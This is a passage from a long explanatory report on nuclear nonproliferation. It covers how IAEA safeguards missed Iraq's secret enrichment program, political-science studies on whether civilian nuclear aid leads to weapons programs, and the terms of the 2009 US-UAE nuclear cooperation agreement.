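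Iraqi scientists estimated that Osirak could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that, and Israeli estimates about four times. Making one significant quantity would have taken four years by the Iraqi estimate and one year by the Israeli one. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating.

Iraq then turned to secret enrichment. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the program, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. His account may be self-serving, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before 1981. If he is right, the bombing destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit and led Iraq to build plants inspectors did not know about.

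Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which sends electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. The United States had used this method to make the Hiroshima bomb's uranium and declassified much of the technology after the war. According to Albright, Iraqi planners chose it partly because the open literature described it well and export control lists did not cover the main equipment. In 1987, a Yugoslav company received a contract to build the first production plant, at Tarmiya. The plant was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, but by August 1990 it was at least a year behind schedule. German experts helped with a separate centrifuge project.

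The IAEA Bulletin (1992) explained that the agency knew little beyond what its inspectors saw at Tuwaitha about twice a year. High earth banks, built to protect against air attack, surrounded parts of the site. A former inspector recalled, in an account published by the American laboratory PNNL, that inspectors did not know what was going on behind the banks. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, reports that much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself.

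More frequent visits to the declared buildings would not have solved the problem. Uranium that a state obtains secretly appears in neither the recorded receipts nor the closing stock, so the accounts still balance. Iraq made a few kilograms of undeclared uranium fuel, even irradiated some of it in the inspected Soviet reactor, and separated about five grams of plutonium, while all the reactor's declared fuel remained in place.

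Inspectors also concentrated their visits in countries that had declared the most nuclear material. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* (1993) criticized how often they visited Germany and Japan and how rarely they visited Iraq. This approach made sense for catching diversion from large civilian plants, but it meant that inspectors paid little attention to Iraq, which had hidden most of its program.

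Baker lists several explanations experts have given for this gap. The governments that negotiated the standard agreement expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. Many also doubted that most countries could build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and they disliked intrusive inspections because of concerns about sovereignty. In Iraq, Western intelligence badly underestimated how far the program had advanced.

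### How inspectors found the program in 1991

The IAEA found the enrichment program only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. On April 3, 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons-related material and facilities and to give inspectors access. Iraq replied on April 18 that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later, Iraq listed the material the agency already knew about.

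Iraqi troops had meanwhile stripped the enrichment equipment from its buildings, and they moved it from site to site by convoy. In late June, inspectors tried to enter a military camp where it was hidden. Guards kept them at the front gate while the convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy as Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On July 7, Iraq admitted to having a large enrichment program. On July 18, the Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

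That autumn, inspectors found documents proving that Iraq had also been designing a weapon. They then supervised the destruction of the plants, and by February 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable material they knew of. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of the agency's reports, records no sign that Iraq had ever made more than a few grams of such material itself. The reports caution that finding no indication of hidden items does not prove there are none.

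### The plan to use the inspected fuel

The inspectors learned only in 1995 that Iraq had also planned to divert material they were checking. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq disclosed more of its past work before he could.

Two weeks after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to extract the HEU from the safeguarded French and Soviet reactor fuel and make a bomb within six months. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to wait for the routine IAEA inspection of November 1990 and then divert all of the HEU. The next inspection would probably have revealed the missing fuel, but Iraq hoped to have almost finished the bomb by then.

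Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, when it was already several months behind schedule. The IAEA later estimated that Iraq could have extracted around 25 kilograms of HEU, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Albright adds that a warhead small enough for an Iraqi missile would have taken much longer.

Baker writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The Iraqi plan is very nearly an exception, and falls outside the definition only because Iraq had not got far and because 25 kilograms of HEU contains slightly less than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that count as a significant quantity. The accounts for this fuel were correct up to the last inspection, but inspectors could not learn from them what the government intended to do afterward. Only more frequent visits, or removing the fuel from the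 country, would have reduced the risk of diversion.

### What changed after 1991

In 1992 the IAEA reaffirmed that comprehensive agreements also covered undeclared material. It also adopted methods that had worked in Iraq. In one of them, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can identify microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are hard to clean out of a building, so a swipe can reveal past nuclear work even after the equipment has been removed.

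Satellite images help inspectors choose where to look. In Iraq the agency first used photographs from American U-2 spy planes, and since late 1999 it has been able to buy detailed commercial satellite images. Baute stresses that inspectors could not tell from pictures alone whether nuclear work was going on inside a building.

The agency also depends on tips from national intelligence services, because it has no spies and no comprehensive method for finding secret sites. Inspectors use the tips to decide where to take swipe samples, and the results can convince governments that would not trust another country's intelligence. States with good intelligence services therefore gain some influence over where inspectors look, and their information can be wrong.

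The Additional Protocol made much of this a standing right, but only in states that accept it. The IAEA counted 144 such states by June 30, 2025, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the Arms Control Association (2026) gave the same total in September 2026. Another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement without the protocol at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The United States has usually pressed its nuclear partners to adopt the protocol, though it accepted a narrower substitute in its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia.

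The record since then is encouraging but short. Under comprehensive agreements alone, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria as well as Iraq. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol was in force there. That could mean that the protocol deters cheating, that the states most likely to cheat avoid it, or that a state has cheated without getting caught.

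### The IAEA's budget and workload

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports just over 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 locations in 2024, or little more than two per location. The amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

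Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget, about $250 million, and have increasingly paid late. That implies a total budget of about $550 million for all the agency's work, including technical assistance and safety. Baker puts the cost of verification at about $150 million in 2022. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon.

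### Detection without enforcement

Critics object that inspections achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1993 that international controls were not enough to stop a determined government. Iraq gave up its program because it had lost a war over Kuwait, and the inspectors who dismantled it had powers that no state would normally accept. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea under a comprehensive agreement showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still built the bomb. Iran ignored most of the Security Council's demands between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). It now tells the agency that monitoring cannot proceed while Iran is under threat of attack.

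Defenders reply that safeguards delay weapons programs and produce evidence. A government that cannot use its declared plants for weapons without risking detection has to build secret ones, which is slow and expensive. Iraq worked at this for about a decade and still had no bomb, although technical problems probably delayed it more than fear of inspectors did. Iran also accepted limits in 2015, after IAEA inspectors had documented its violations for years and other governments had imposed sanctions, applying pressure that the IAEA could not.

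Iraq was later the clearest case of governments disregarding good evidence. Inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. Baute recalls that worst-case readings of vague intelligence had gone unchecked while they were away. On March 7, 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program and needed more time. The United States and its allies invaded that month. The American-led survey team that searched the country afterward also concluded that Iraq had not restarted the program.

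## Does civilian nuclear help make weapons programs more likely? The statistical studies

India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a reactor it had received as aid, while Taiwan and South Korea gave up weapons work partly because they depended on American supplies. Individual cases point in both directions, so political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to see whether those that received civilian help were more likely to seek or build nuclear weapons. Their answers differ, largely because they measured different kinds of help.

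### Counting cooperation agreements

Matthew Fuhrmann makes the broadest case that civilian nuclear help spreads weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He found the pattern even for help that suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof."

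Fuhrmann explains the link by arguing that civilian help makes a weapons program cheaper. A government that already has reactors and trained engineers may respond to a threat by building a bomb, even if the same threat would not have persuaded it to start from nothing. He developed this argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, and summarized it for the Council on Foreign Relations. He found that states were much more likely to want nuclear weapons, and to build them, after accumulating assistance, particularly if an international crisis followed. If he is right, a supplier cannot judge the risk from the recipient's situation at signing, because the crisis may come years later.

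An agreement is only a rough measure of help, since some agreements lead to large transfers and others to almost nothing. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor during the period studied. They include Luxembourg and New Zealand, as well as five countries that Miller counts as having pursued nuclear weapons: Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. These five can therefore count as recipients of civilian help in a study of agreements, but as countries that sought weapons without a nuclear energy program in a study of power reactors. This accounts for part of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller.

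In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical cooperation that the IAEA provides to its members. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. But IAEA aid is usually modest, as it was in Iran, and it is hard to see how such small sums could decide whether a country builds a bomb. Governments already interested in weapons may have asked for this kind of help more often.

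### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines only "sensitive" assistance, in which one state helps another design or build nuclear weapons, gives it significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helps it build enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. It does not count help with ordinary reactors, uranium mining, fuel services or scientific exchanges.

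Kroenig required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. France supplied five of them. The United States is not listed as a supplier, which suggests that the most dangerous transfers mostly happened outside Atoms for Peace.

That conclusion depends partly on how Kroenig defined sensitive help, and he concedes that the line is often fuzzy in practice. His definition covers hot cells for reprocessing, which the United States provided with the Tehran reactor in 1967. Yet he dates Iran's first sensitive help to the 1980s and names China and Pakistan as the suppliers. He also omits American shipments of HEU for research reactors, even though some allies accumulated many times a significant quantity. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, points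 out in a review of Kroenig's later book that the definition also excludes Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, even though the United States essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb.

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. The data covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years (each one country observed for one year). Kroenig also accounted for income, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade.

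Sensitive assistance raised the risk of getting the bomb by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 times, calculated from Kroenig's reported standard error. Industrial capacity had a larger estimated effect. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of those that did not.

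Multiplying a very small risk by eight still leaves a small risk. If a country had a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year, sensitive help would raise it to about 0.8 percent. Nine of the twelve recipients still had no bomb in 2000, though North Korea tested one in 2006.

Only China, Israel and Pakistan both received sensitive help and acquired nuclear weapons during the period, so the estimate depends on three countries. Removing any one did not change the finding, but removing any two made it statistically insignificant. Kroenig says this is unsurprising, since only one positive case remains. That is true, but a historian who reclassified two of the countries could therefore overturn the result.

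The historical evidence for those three countries is stronger than the statistics. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan weapon designs, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. This help saved the recipients years of trial and error. Iraq, by contrast, tried several enrichment methods without success.

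Kroenig's comparison with countries that failed is less convincing. He cites Egypt as a state that suppliers repeatedly turned away and that never got a bomb, but his own list shows Egypt receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980. Egypt may have received too little help to matter. If so, a yes-or-no measure of assistance misses an important difference between Egypt and Israel.

### Ordinary reactors

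Four scholars, including Bluth and Kroenig, responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange in *International Security* that Fuhrmann coauthored. Kroenig had already obtained a result that is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. In a footnote to his 2009 article, he reported that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the model.

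Kroenig suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian help. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often make it harder for developing countries to build up the capacity to make weapons. But suppliers may also have preferred to sell reactors to countries that had no interest in a bomb, in which case the reactors didn't prevent any weapons programs.

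Miller examined power reactors directly, leaving out research reactors because many countries that have one never went on to generate nuclear electricity. He compared how often countries with and without nuclear energy programs began pursuing weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2000.

The answer depends on whether a country counts as having an energy program once it starts building a power reactor or only once one is operating. Countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons program, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, countries with an energy program had the higher chance, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, though the second comes close.

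These percentages represent very few events. In Miller's table, weapons programs began in four of the 780 country-years with a reactor operating or under construction (0.51 percent) and in eleven of the other 5,418. One of the four was Iran, where work on the Bushehr power station had stopped by the time the weapons program began. When Miller left Iran out of his simplest model, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer close to statistical significance.

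Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which makes a weapons program easier whether or not they have reactors. Miller therefore ran nine models, using three measures of an energy program with different sets of controls. The estimated effect was negative in seven models and not statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level in any of the nine. In the model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons program were 40 percent higher for countries with an energy program. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

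Miller acknowledges that with so few cases it is hard to get a statistically significant result. His study is good evidence against a large effect, such as a tenfold increase in risk, but it cannot exclude a moderate one, such as a 40 percent increase, which would still matter to a government deciding whether to sell a reactor.

### Why energy programs might hold countries back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that it also makes building one politically harder, because foreign governments watch energy programs closely and a country that relies on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

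To test the first reason, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, and in 52 percent of the others. For countries with reactors, they overestimated the program in nearly half of the assessments and got about 37 percent right, only slightly more than the 33 percent they got right for other countries. So analysts were more suspicious of countries with reactors, but not clearly better informed. Suspicion may be enough to bring early pressure. The sample could be skewed, however, because the government chooses which assessments to declassify.

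Countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy program also faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for countries that pursued weapons without one. Miller thinks the threat of sanctions matters more than the sanctions themselves, because governments that fear losing their fuel supply may never start a weapons program. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

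Sweden shows how this dependence can develop. Its government set up a nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons program, since the reactors would produce plutonium along with electricity. By the early 1960s, its reactors used American heavy water, and making weapons with them would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden also lacked a reprocessing plant, which it could not have justified on commercial grounds before 1975. Swedish officials then concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense, which meant buying American fuel and accepting inspections. This dependence gave Washington a way to discourage a Swedish weapons program. Miller considers this a significant reason for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, though not the only one.

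France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while running energy programs. France faced no American sanctions, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders saw little to gain by giving up the bomb because they believed sanctions would continue over apartheid. South Africa had also used its energy program to justify an enrichment plant, and American intelligence mostly underestimated its weapons work. An energy program therefore restrains a government only if the threat of sanctions is credible and the government expects relief if it complies.

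### When countries that want weapons seek help first

All of these studies have a selection problem, because governments that receive nuclear help differ from those that do not. A government that wants the option of building a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, training or a reprocessing plant, so help and weapons programs would tend to occur in the same countries even if the help had no effect.

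The following table uses invented numbers for 200 countries. Forty face a serious threat, and 30 percent of those start a weapons program. The other 160 are secure, and 2.5 percent of those start one. Receiving help does not change either rate. The threatened countries are more eager for nuclear technology, so more of them obtain it.

| Invented group | Countries | Start a weapons program | Share |
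|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with help | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Threatened, without help | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Secure, with help | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Secure, without help | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| All countries with help | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| All countries without help | 130 | 6 | 5% |

Comparing threatened countries with each other, and secure countries with each other, would show that help made no difference to the risk. A researcher who saw only the last two rows would instead conclude that help roughly triples it.

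Researchers try to make this kind of comparison by controlling for rivalries, alliances and wealth. Kroenig also used matching, which pairs each observation of a country that had received sensitive help with a similar observation of a country that had not. In the matched sample of 280 country-years, the estimated risk with help was about 13 times the risk without it, a larger ratio than before matching. But researchers can match countries only on characteristics they have measured, and they have no data on whether a leader privately wanted a bomb.

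*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers also choose whom to help, mainly for strategic reasons, and offer civilian nuclear help to allies, enemies of their enemies and democracies. An enemy's enemy often has dangerous neighbors and its own reasons to want a bomb, which would make help seem more likely to lead to weapons programs than it is. An ally may rely on its protector's nuclear weapons instead of seeking its own, which would have the opposite effect. The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

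The order of events gives some evidence of selection. Miller lists ten countries that pursued weapons while they also had a nuclear energy program. Five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors only after their weapons programs had started. Only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972, two years before the first sensitive help in Kroenig's data, so that help cannot explain why the program started, though it could still explain why it succeeded.

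When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programs, the risk of acquiring a bomb was still about 4.4 times as high for those that received sensitive help as for those that did not. All 18 had shown some interest in weapons, so this comparison removes much of the difference in motive, but not all of it, because the most determined governments may also have tried hardest to find a supplier.

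Selection could also bias Miller's result if suppliers refused to sell power reactors to the riskiest countries. Miller found only one case in which outsiders prevented a power reactor, in Libya, which already had a weapons program. He also found that countries with energy programs were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies. His models control for these alliances, but the governments of countries with energy programs may have felt secure for other reasons missing from the data.

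### What counts as a weapons program

Researchers also disagree about which countries had weapons programs and when those programs began. Miller uses a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a country as pursuing weapons once it takes important steps, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. Way does not count countries that seriously considered a bomb but went no further, such as Sweden and Switzerland. Other scholars, including Philipp Bleek, have drawn up different lists.

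North Korea is especially hard to classify. It kept its reactors secret for years and apparently never connected them to power lines, so Miller counts it as having no energy program. But an American-led consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s. The table gives Miller's figures for the share of weapons programs that produced a bomb, with North Korea classified each way.

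| List of weapons programs | Does North Korea count as having an energy program? | Success with an energy program | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way | No | 44% | 38% |
| Way | Yes | 50% | 29% |
| Bleek | No | 50% | 60% |
| Bleek | Yes | 55% | 50% |

Way's list contains only 17 weapons programs in this period, seven of them successful. Moving North Korea from one group to the other widens the gap in success rates from 6 percentage points to 21, and using Bleek's list instead can reverse it. These comparisons therefore don't reliably show whether an energy program helps a government finish a bomb.

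### Which help is most dangerous, and to whom

Help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design is the most dangerous kind. The statistical evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on three countries, but it agrees with the detailed histories and with the fact that getting bomb material is the main obstacle to building a weapon. The danger is greatest in a country that already wants a bomb and has the industry to use what it receives. Kroenig also found a higher risk in countries with long-standing military rivals and a lower risk in those with a nuclear-armed ally, though these results were weaker.

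The evidence on ordinary help is mixed. Fuhrmann's finding covers training and research reactors, which Miller did not test, so Miller's result does not refute it. Miller suggests that power programs may be safer than smaller forms of cooperation because they attract more attention and governments have more to lose if they end. A government can manage without a training course or a small IAEA project more easily than without the fuel for a large share of its electricity. This would explain both sets of results, but so would selection, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

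Counting only finished bombs also leaves out countries that have acquired the means to build one. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programs. He argues that having these facilities is much less dangerous than having an arsenal. Still, such a country could build a bomb fairly quickly if its government decided to.

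The main estimates use data that end in 2000, when the United States had more influence over the nuclear market. In 2017, only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, sees new reasons to question whether past success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons will continue, and examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators. If countries held back from building weapons because they relied on American fuel and feared American sanctions, as Miller argues, energy programs could become riskier as other suppliers take over.

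Kroenig's finding gives suppliers a reason to ask buyers to promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Miller also wants to stop these technologies from spreading, but he advises the United States not to demand that promise in its agreements. Buyers could turn to Russia or another supplier without this condition, and Washington would lose the leverage it gets from supplying their reactors and fuel.

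## The United Arab Emirates, 2009: an agreement that rules out enrichment and reprocessing

In the 123 agreement it signed with the United States on May 21, 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became the first partner to accept a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing, which Miller advises against demanding. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in August 2010, according to Kerr and Nikitin, and the name stuck. Most of its other terms are required by American law for every partner without nuclear weapons, so the agreement also shows how American nuclear exports work today.

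### Nine conditions for every partner

The 1954 law required three guarantees from a partner country: that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, not use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, and not pass it on except as agreed (Nephew, 2020, *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*). Congress raised the number of conditions to nine in the 1978 act that followed India's nuclear test. The table compares these nine conditions with the UAE's terms, which appear in full in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009).

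| What American law requires | How the UAE agreement applies it |
|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards on everything supplied, with no end date | The safeguards terms outlast the agreement for as long as any supplied item remains in the UAE |
| IAEA safeguards on all the partner's other nuclear material | Safeguards cover "all nuclear activities" in the UAE or under its control |
| No use in nuclear explosives or for any military purpose | The ban extends to research on explosives, but a military base may draw electricity from the ordinary grid |
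| A right of return if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards | The right also applies to serious breaches of the other main terms |
| No transfer to another country without American consent | The United States consents in advance to shipments of used fuel to France or Britain |
| Adequate physical security | Security must at least match the IAEA's recommendations |
| American approval before the partner enriches or reprocesses supplied material | The UAE may not enrich or reprocess any material on its territory |
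| American approval of the places where the partner stores plutonium or HEU | The two governments must agree on storage sites in advance |
| The same conditions for anything the partner makes with sensitive technology from the United States | The United States will not transfer such technology under the agreement |

Several of these conditions also cover material that the partner makes with American exports, such as plutonium that forms in American fuel. A supplier therefore needs a rule for fuel of mixed origin, and Canada and India had failed to find one for CIRUS in 1960. Under the UAE agreement, when another country supplied the reactor, American consent rights apply to the plutonium in proportion to the American share of the fuel. If a quarter of the fuel is American, the rights apply to a quarter of the plutonium. They apply to all of it if the United States supplied the reactor.

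The agreement also requires the two governments to arrange equivalent checks immediately if IAEA inspections break down. American inspectors could then review plant designs, demand records and take their own measurements. This would be useful if the agency ran out of money, but much less so if the UAE had expelled the inspectors, because the Americans would need the same government's permission to enter.

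### What the right of return can achieve

U.S. law gives Washington the right to demand its exports back after a nuclear explosion or the end of safeguards. The UAE agreement extends this right to material violations of its terms on storage, retransfer, enrichment, reprocessing, physical security, military use and safeguards. Before acting on such a violation, Washington must consider whether it was deliberate. If it was not deliberate and the UAE could correct it, Washington must try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so.

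The United States must also pay fair market value for anything it takes back. Payment removes one reason for the UAE to resist, but the goods still cannot leave unless the government in power allows it. The right is also easier to use for some exports than for others. Nobody can realistically send back a power reactor that has been running for years. A ship can carry fuel away in casks, but Iran still kept its original American HEU for decades after relations collapsed.

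A separate clause, modeled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt, applies even without a breach. In "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint," Washington can require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to the United States or a third country. If American officials feared that a friendly government was about to fall, they could invoke the clause while that government was still in power and able to cooperate.

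### Review, licenses and termination

Before Congress sees an agreement, the State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions and assesses whether its controls are adequate. A classified annex summarizes the relevant intelligence. The president must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote American defense and security and will not pose "an unreasonable risk" to them.

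Congress then has 90 days to review the agreement, 30 for consultation with the foreign affairs committees and 60 for consideration by both houses. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents effectively need two-thirds of each house. If the president has exempted the partner from any of the conditions, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. A 2019 law also requires the president to justify any new agreement with a government that has no Additional Protocol in force.

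The 90 days are days of "continuous session," so longer recesses do not count. President Barack Obama submitted the UAE agreement on the day of signing, and the review ended on October 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The review took 149 calendar days. The agreement entered into force on December 17, 2009, for 30 years.

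At that point the agreement permits trade, but buyers are not guaranteed deliveries, as India discovered at Tarapur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to license exports of reactors and fuel separately, and each time it checks for safeguards, physical security and guarantees of peaceful use. The NRC's chairman supported the UAE agreement in March 2009 but pointed out that the country was only beginning to build the laws and institutions needed for safe nuclear power. The NRC would have to be satisfied on every licensing requirement before it approved any export.

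A separate rule, Part 810 of the federal energy regulations, covers know-how. Under it, the Secretary of Energy authorizes American companies to share unclassified reactor designs, operating information, training and help with making fuel. The State Department must concur, and the secretary also consults the NRC and the Commerce and Defense Departments. Some destinations have general authorization for certain activities, and Kerr and Nikitin note that the list of these destinations depends mainly on which countries have 123 agreements.

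A Part 810 authorization does not require a 123 agreement, however. Before the UAE's 123 agreement was in force, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman authorized the American engineering firm CH2M Hill, which was managing the country's nuclear program, to transfer information and assistance. Officials could reasonably treat advice on planning a power program as low-risk. But know-how, unlike other nuclear exports, can never be recovered, and the United States was sharing it before securing the right to recover anything else it exported.

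American law also requires exports to stop if a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, ends or materially violates its IAEA safeguards, or does work of direct significance for making a nuclear explosive and fails to make enough progress toward stopping. Exports must also stop if any partner materially violates its agreement with the United States or helps another country obtain a bomb. The cutoff takes effect only when the president formally determines that one of these conditions has been met. The president can also waive it, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the waiver within 60 days of session. A partner that matters to Washington for other reasons therefore has some chance of keeping its supplies.

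### How the UAE's promise became binding

The UAE had already renounced enrichment and reprocessing as a matter of policy in a 2008 white paper. American negotiators made the promise enforceable in stages. Inside U.S. Trade reported that a draft meant for signature in November 2008 allowed the United States to stop cooperation and ask for its material back only if the UAE exploded a nuclear bomb. Critics objected that this would not prevent enrichment. The version Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed on January 15, 2009, let the United States end the agreement if the UAE enriched uranium or reprocessed fuel.

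The Obama administration reopened the text and added Article 7, under which the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory." These include plants for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and making plutonium fuel. Under the January version, the UAE could have chosen to enrich uranium and lost American cooperation as a result. Under the final agreement, which took effect in December 2009, enrichment is itself a violation. Ending the agreement would not by itself lift the ban, because Article 7 stays in effect while American items covered by the agreement remain in the country.

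Critics objected that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Article 7 partly addresses this objection, since it bans enrichment and reprocessing plants in the UAE regardless of who builds them. But the United States can withdraw only its own goods and cooperation, so the UAE would lose less by breaking the promise if it bought most of its nuclear equipment elsewhere. The ban also applies only on UAE territory, so the country could still buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad.

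The second addition was the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. For the first time in such an agreement, the partner had to bring the protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. The UAE did so in December 2010. It also had to give up its Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for states with almost no nuclear material. Otherwise the UAE could have started preparing for nuclear power while the IAEA still had little right to inspect its work.

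Third, the UAE obtained a guarantee of equal treatment, also based on the agreement with Egypt. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details and for talks about amending its own agreement.

Menton (2026) writes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that the clause permits revision in that case. The clause only requires the United States to consult about "the possibility of amending" the agreement, and any change needs the consent of both governments. Refusing to amend it would still be awkward for Washington, which confirmed in writing that the UAE would not get worse terms. The clause matters more now that the United States has agreed to terms with Saudi Arabia that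 leave open a path to enrichment.

### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE gave up very little that it could have used in 2009. According to the American assessment, it had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in the nuclear field. It planned to hire a foreign consortium to build, run and partly own its first nuclear power stations while its citizens learned the work, as it had done in the oil industry. Enrichment would have made little commercial sense for a newcomer. Menton notes that most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium on the world market than to produce it.

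The UAE needed electricity. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* reports that fossil fuels supplied over 95 percent of the country's power before its first reactors started, and that it relies on electricity to desalinate its drinking water. A nuclear program in the Persian Gulf was bound to attract suspicion, and the UAE wanted the confidence of governments whose companies it hoped to hire. In the UAE Embassy's *President Obama Advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement*, Hamad Al Kaabi, the country's representative to the IAEA, presented the policy as a model for nuclear energy "without increasing the risk of nuclear proliferation."

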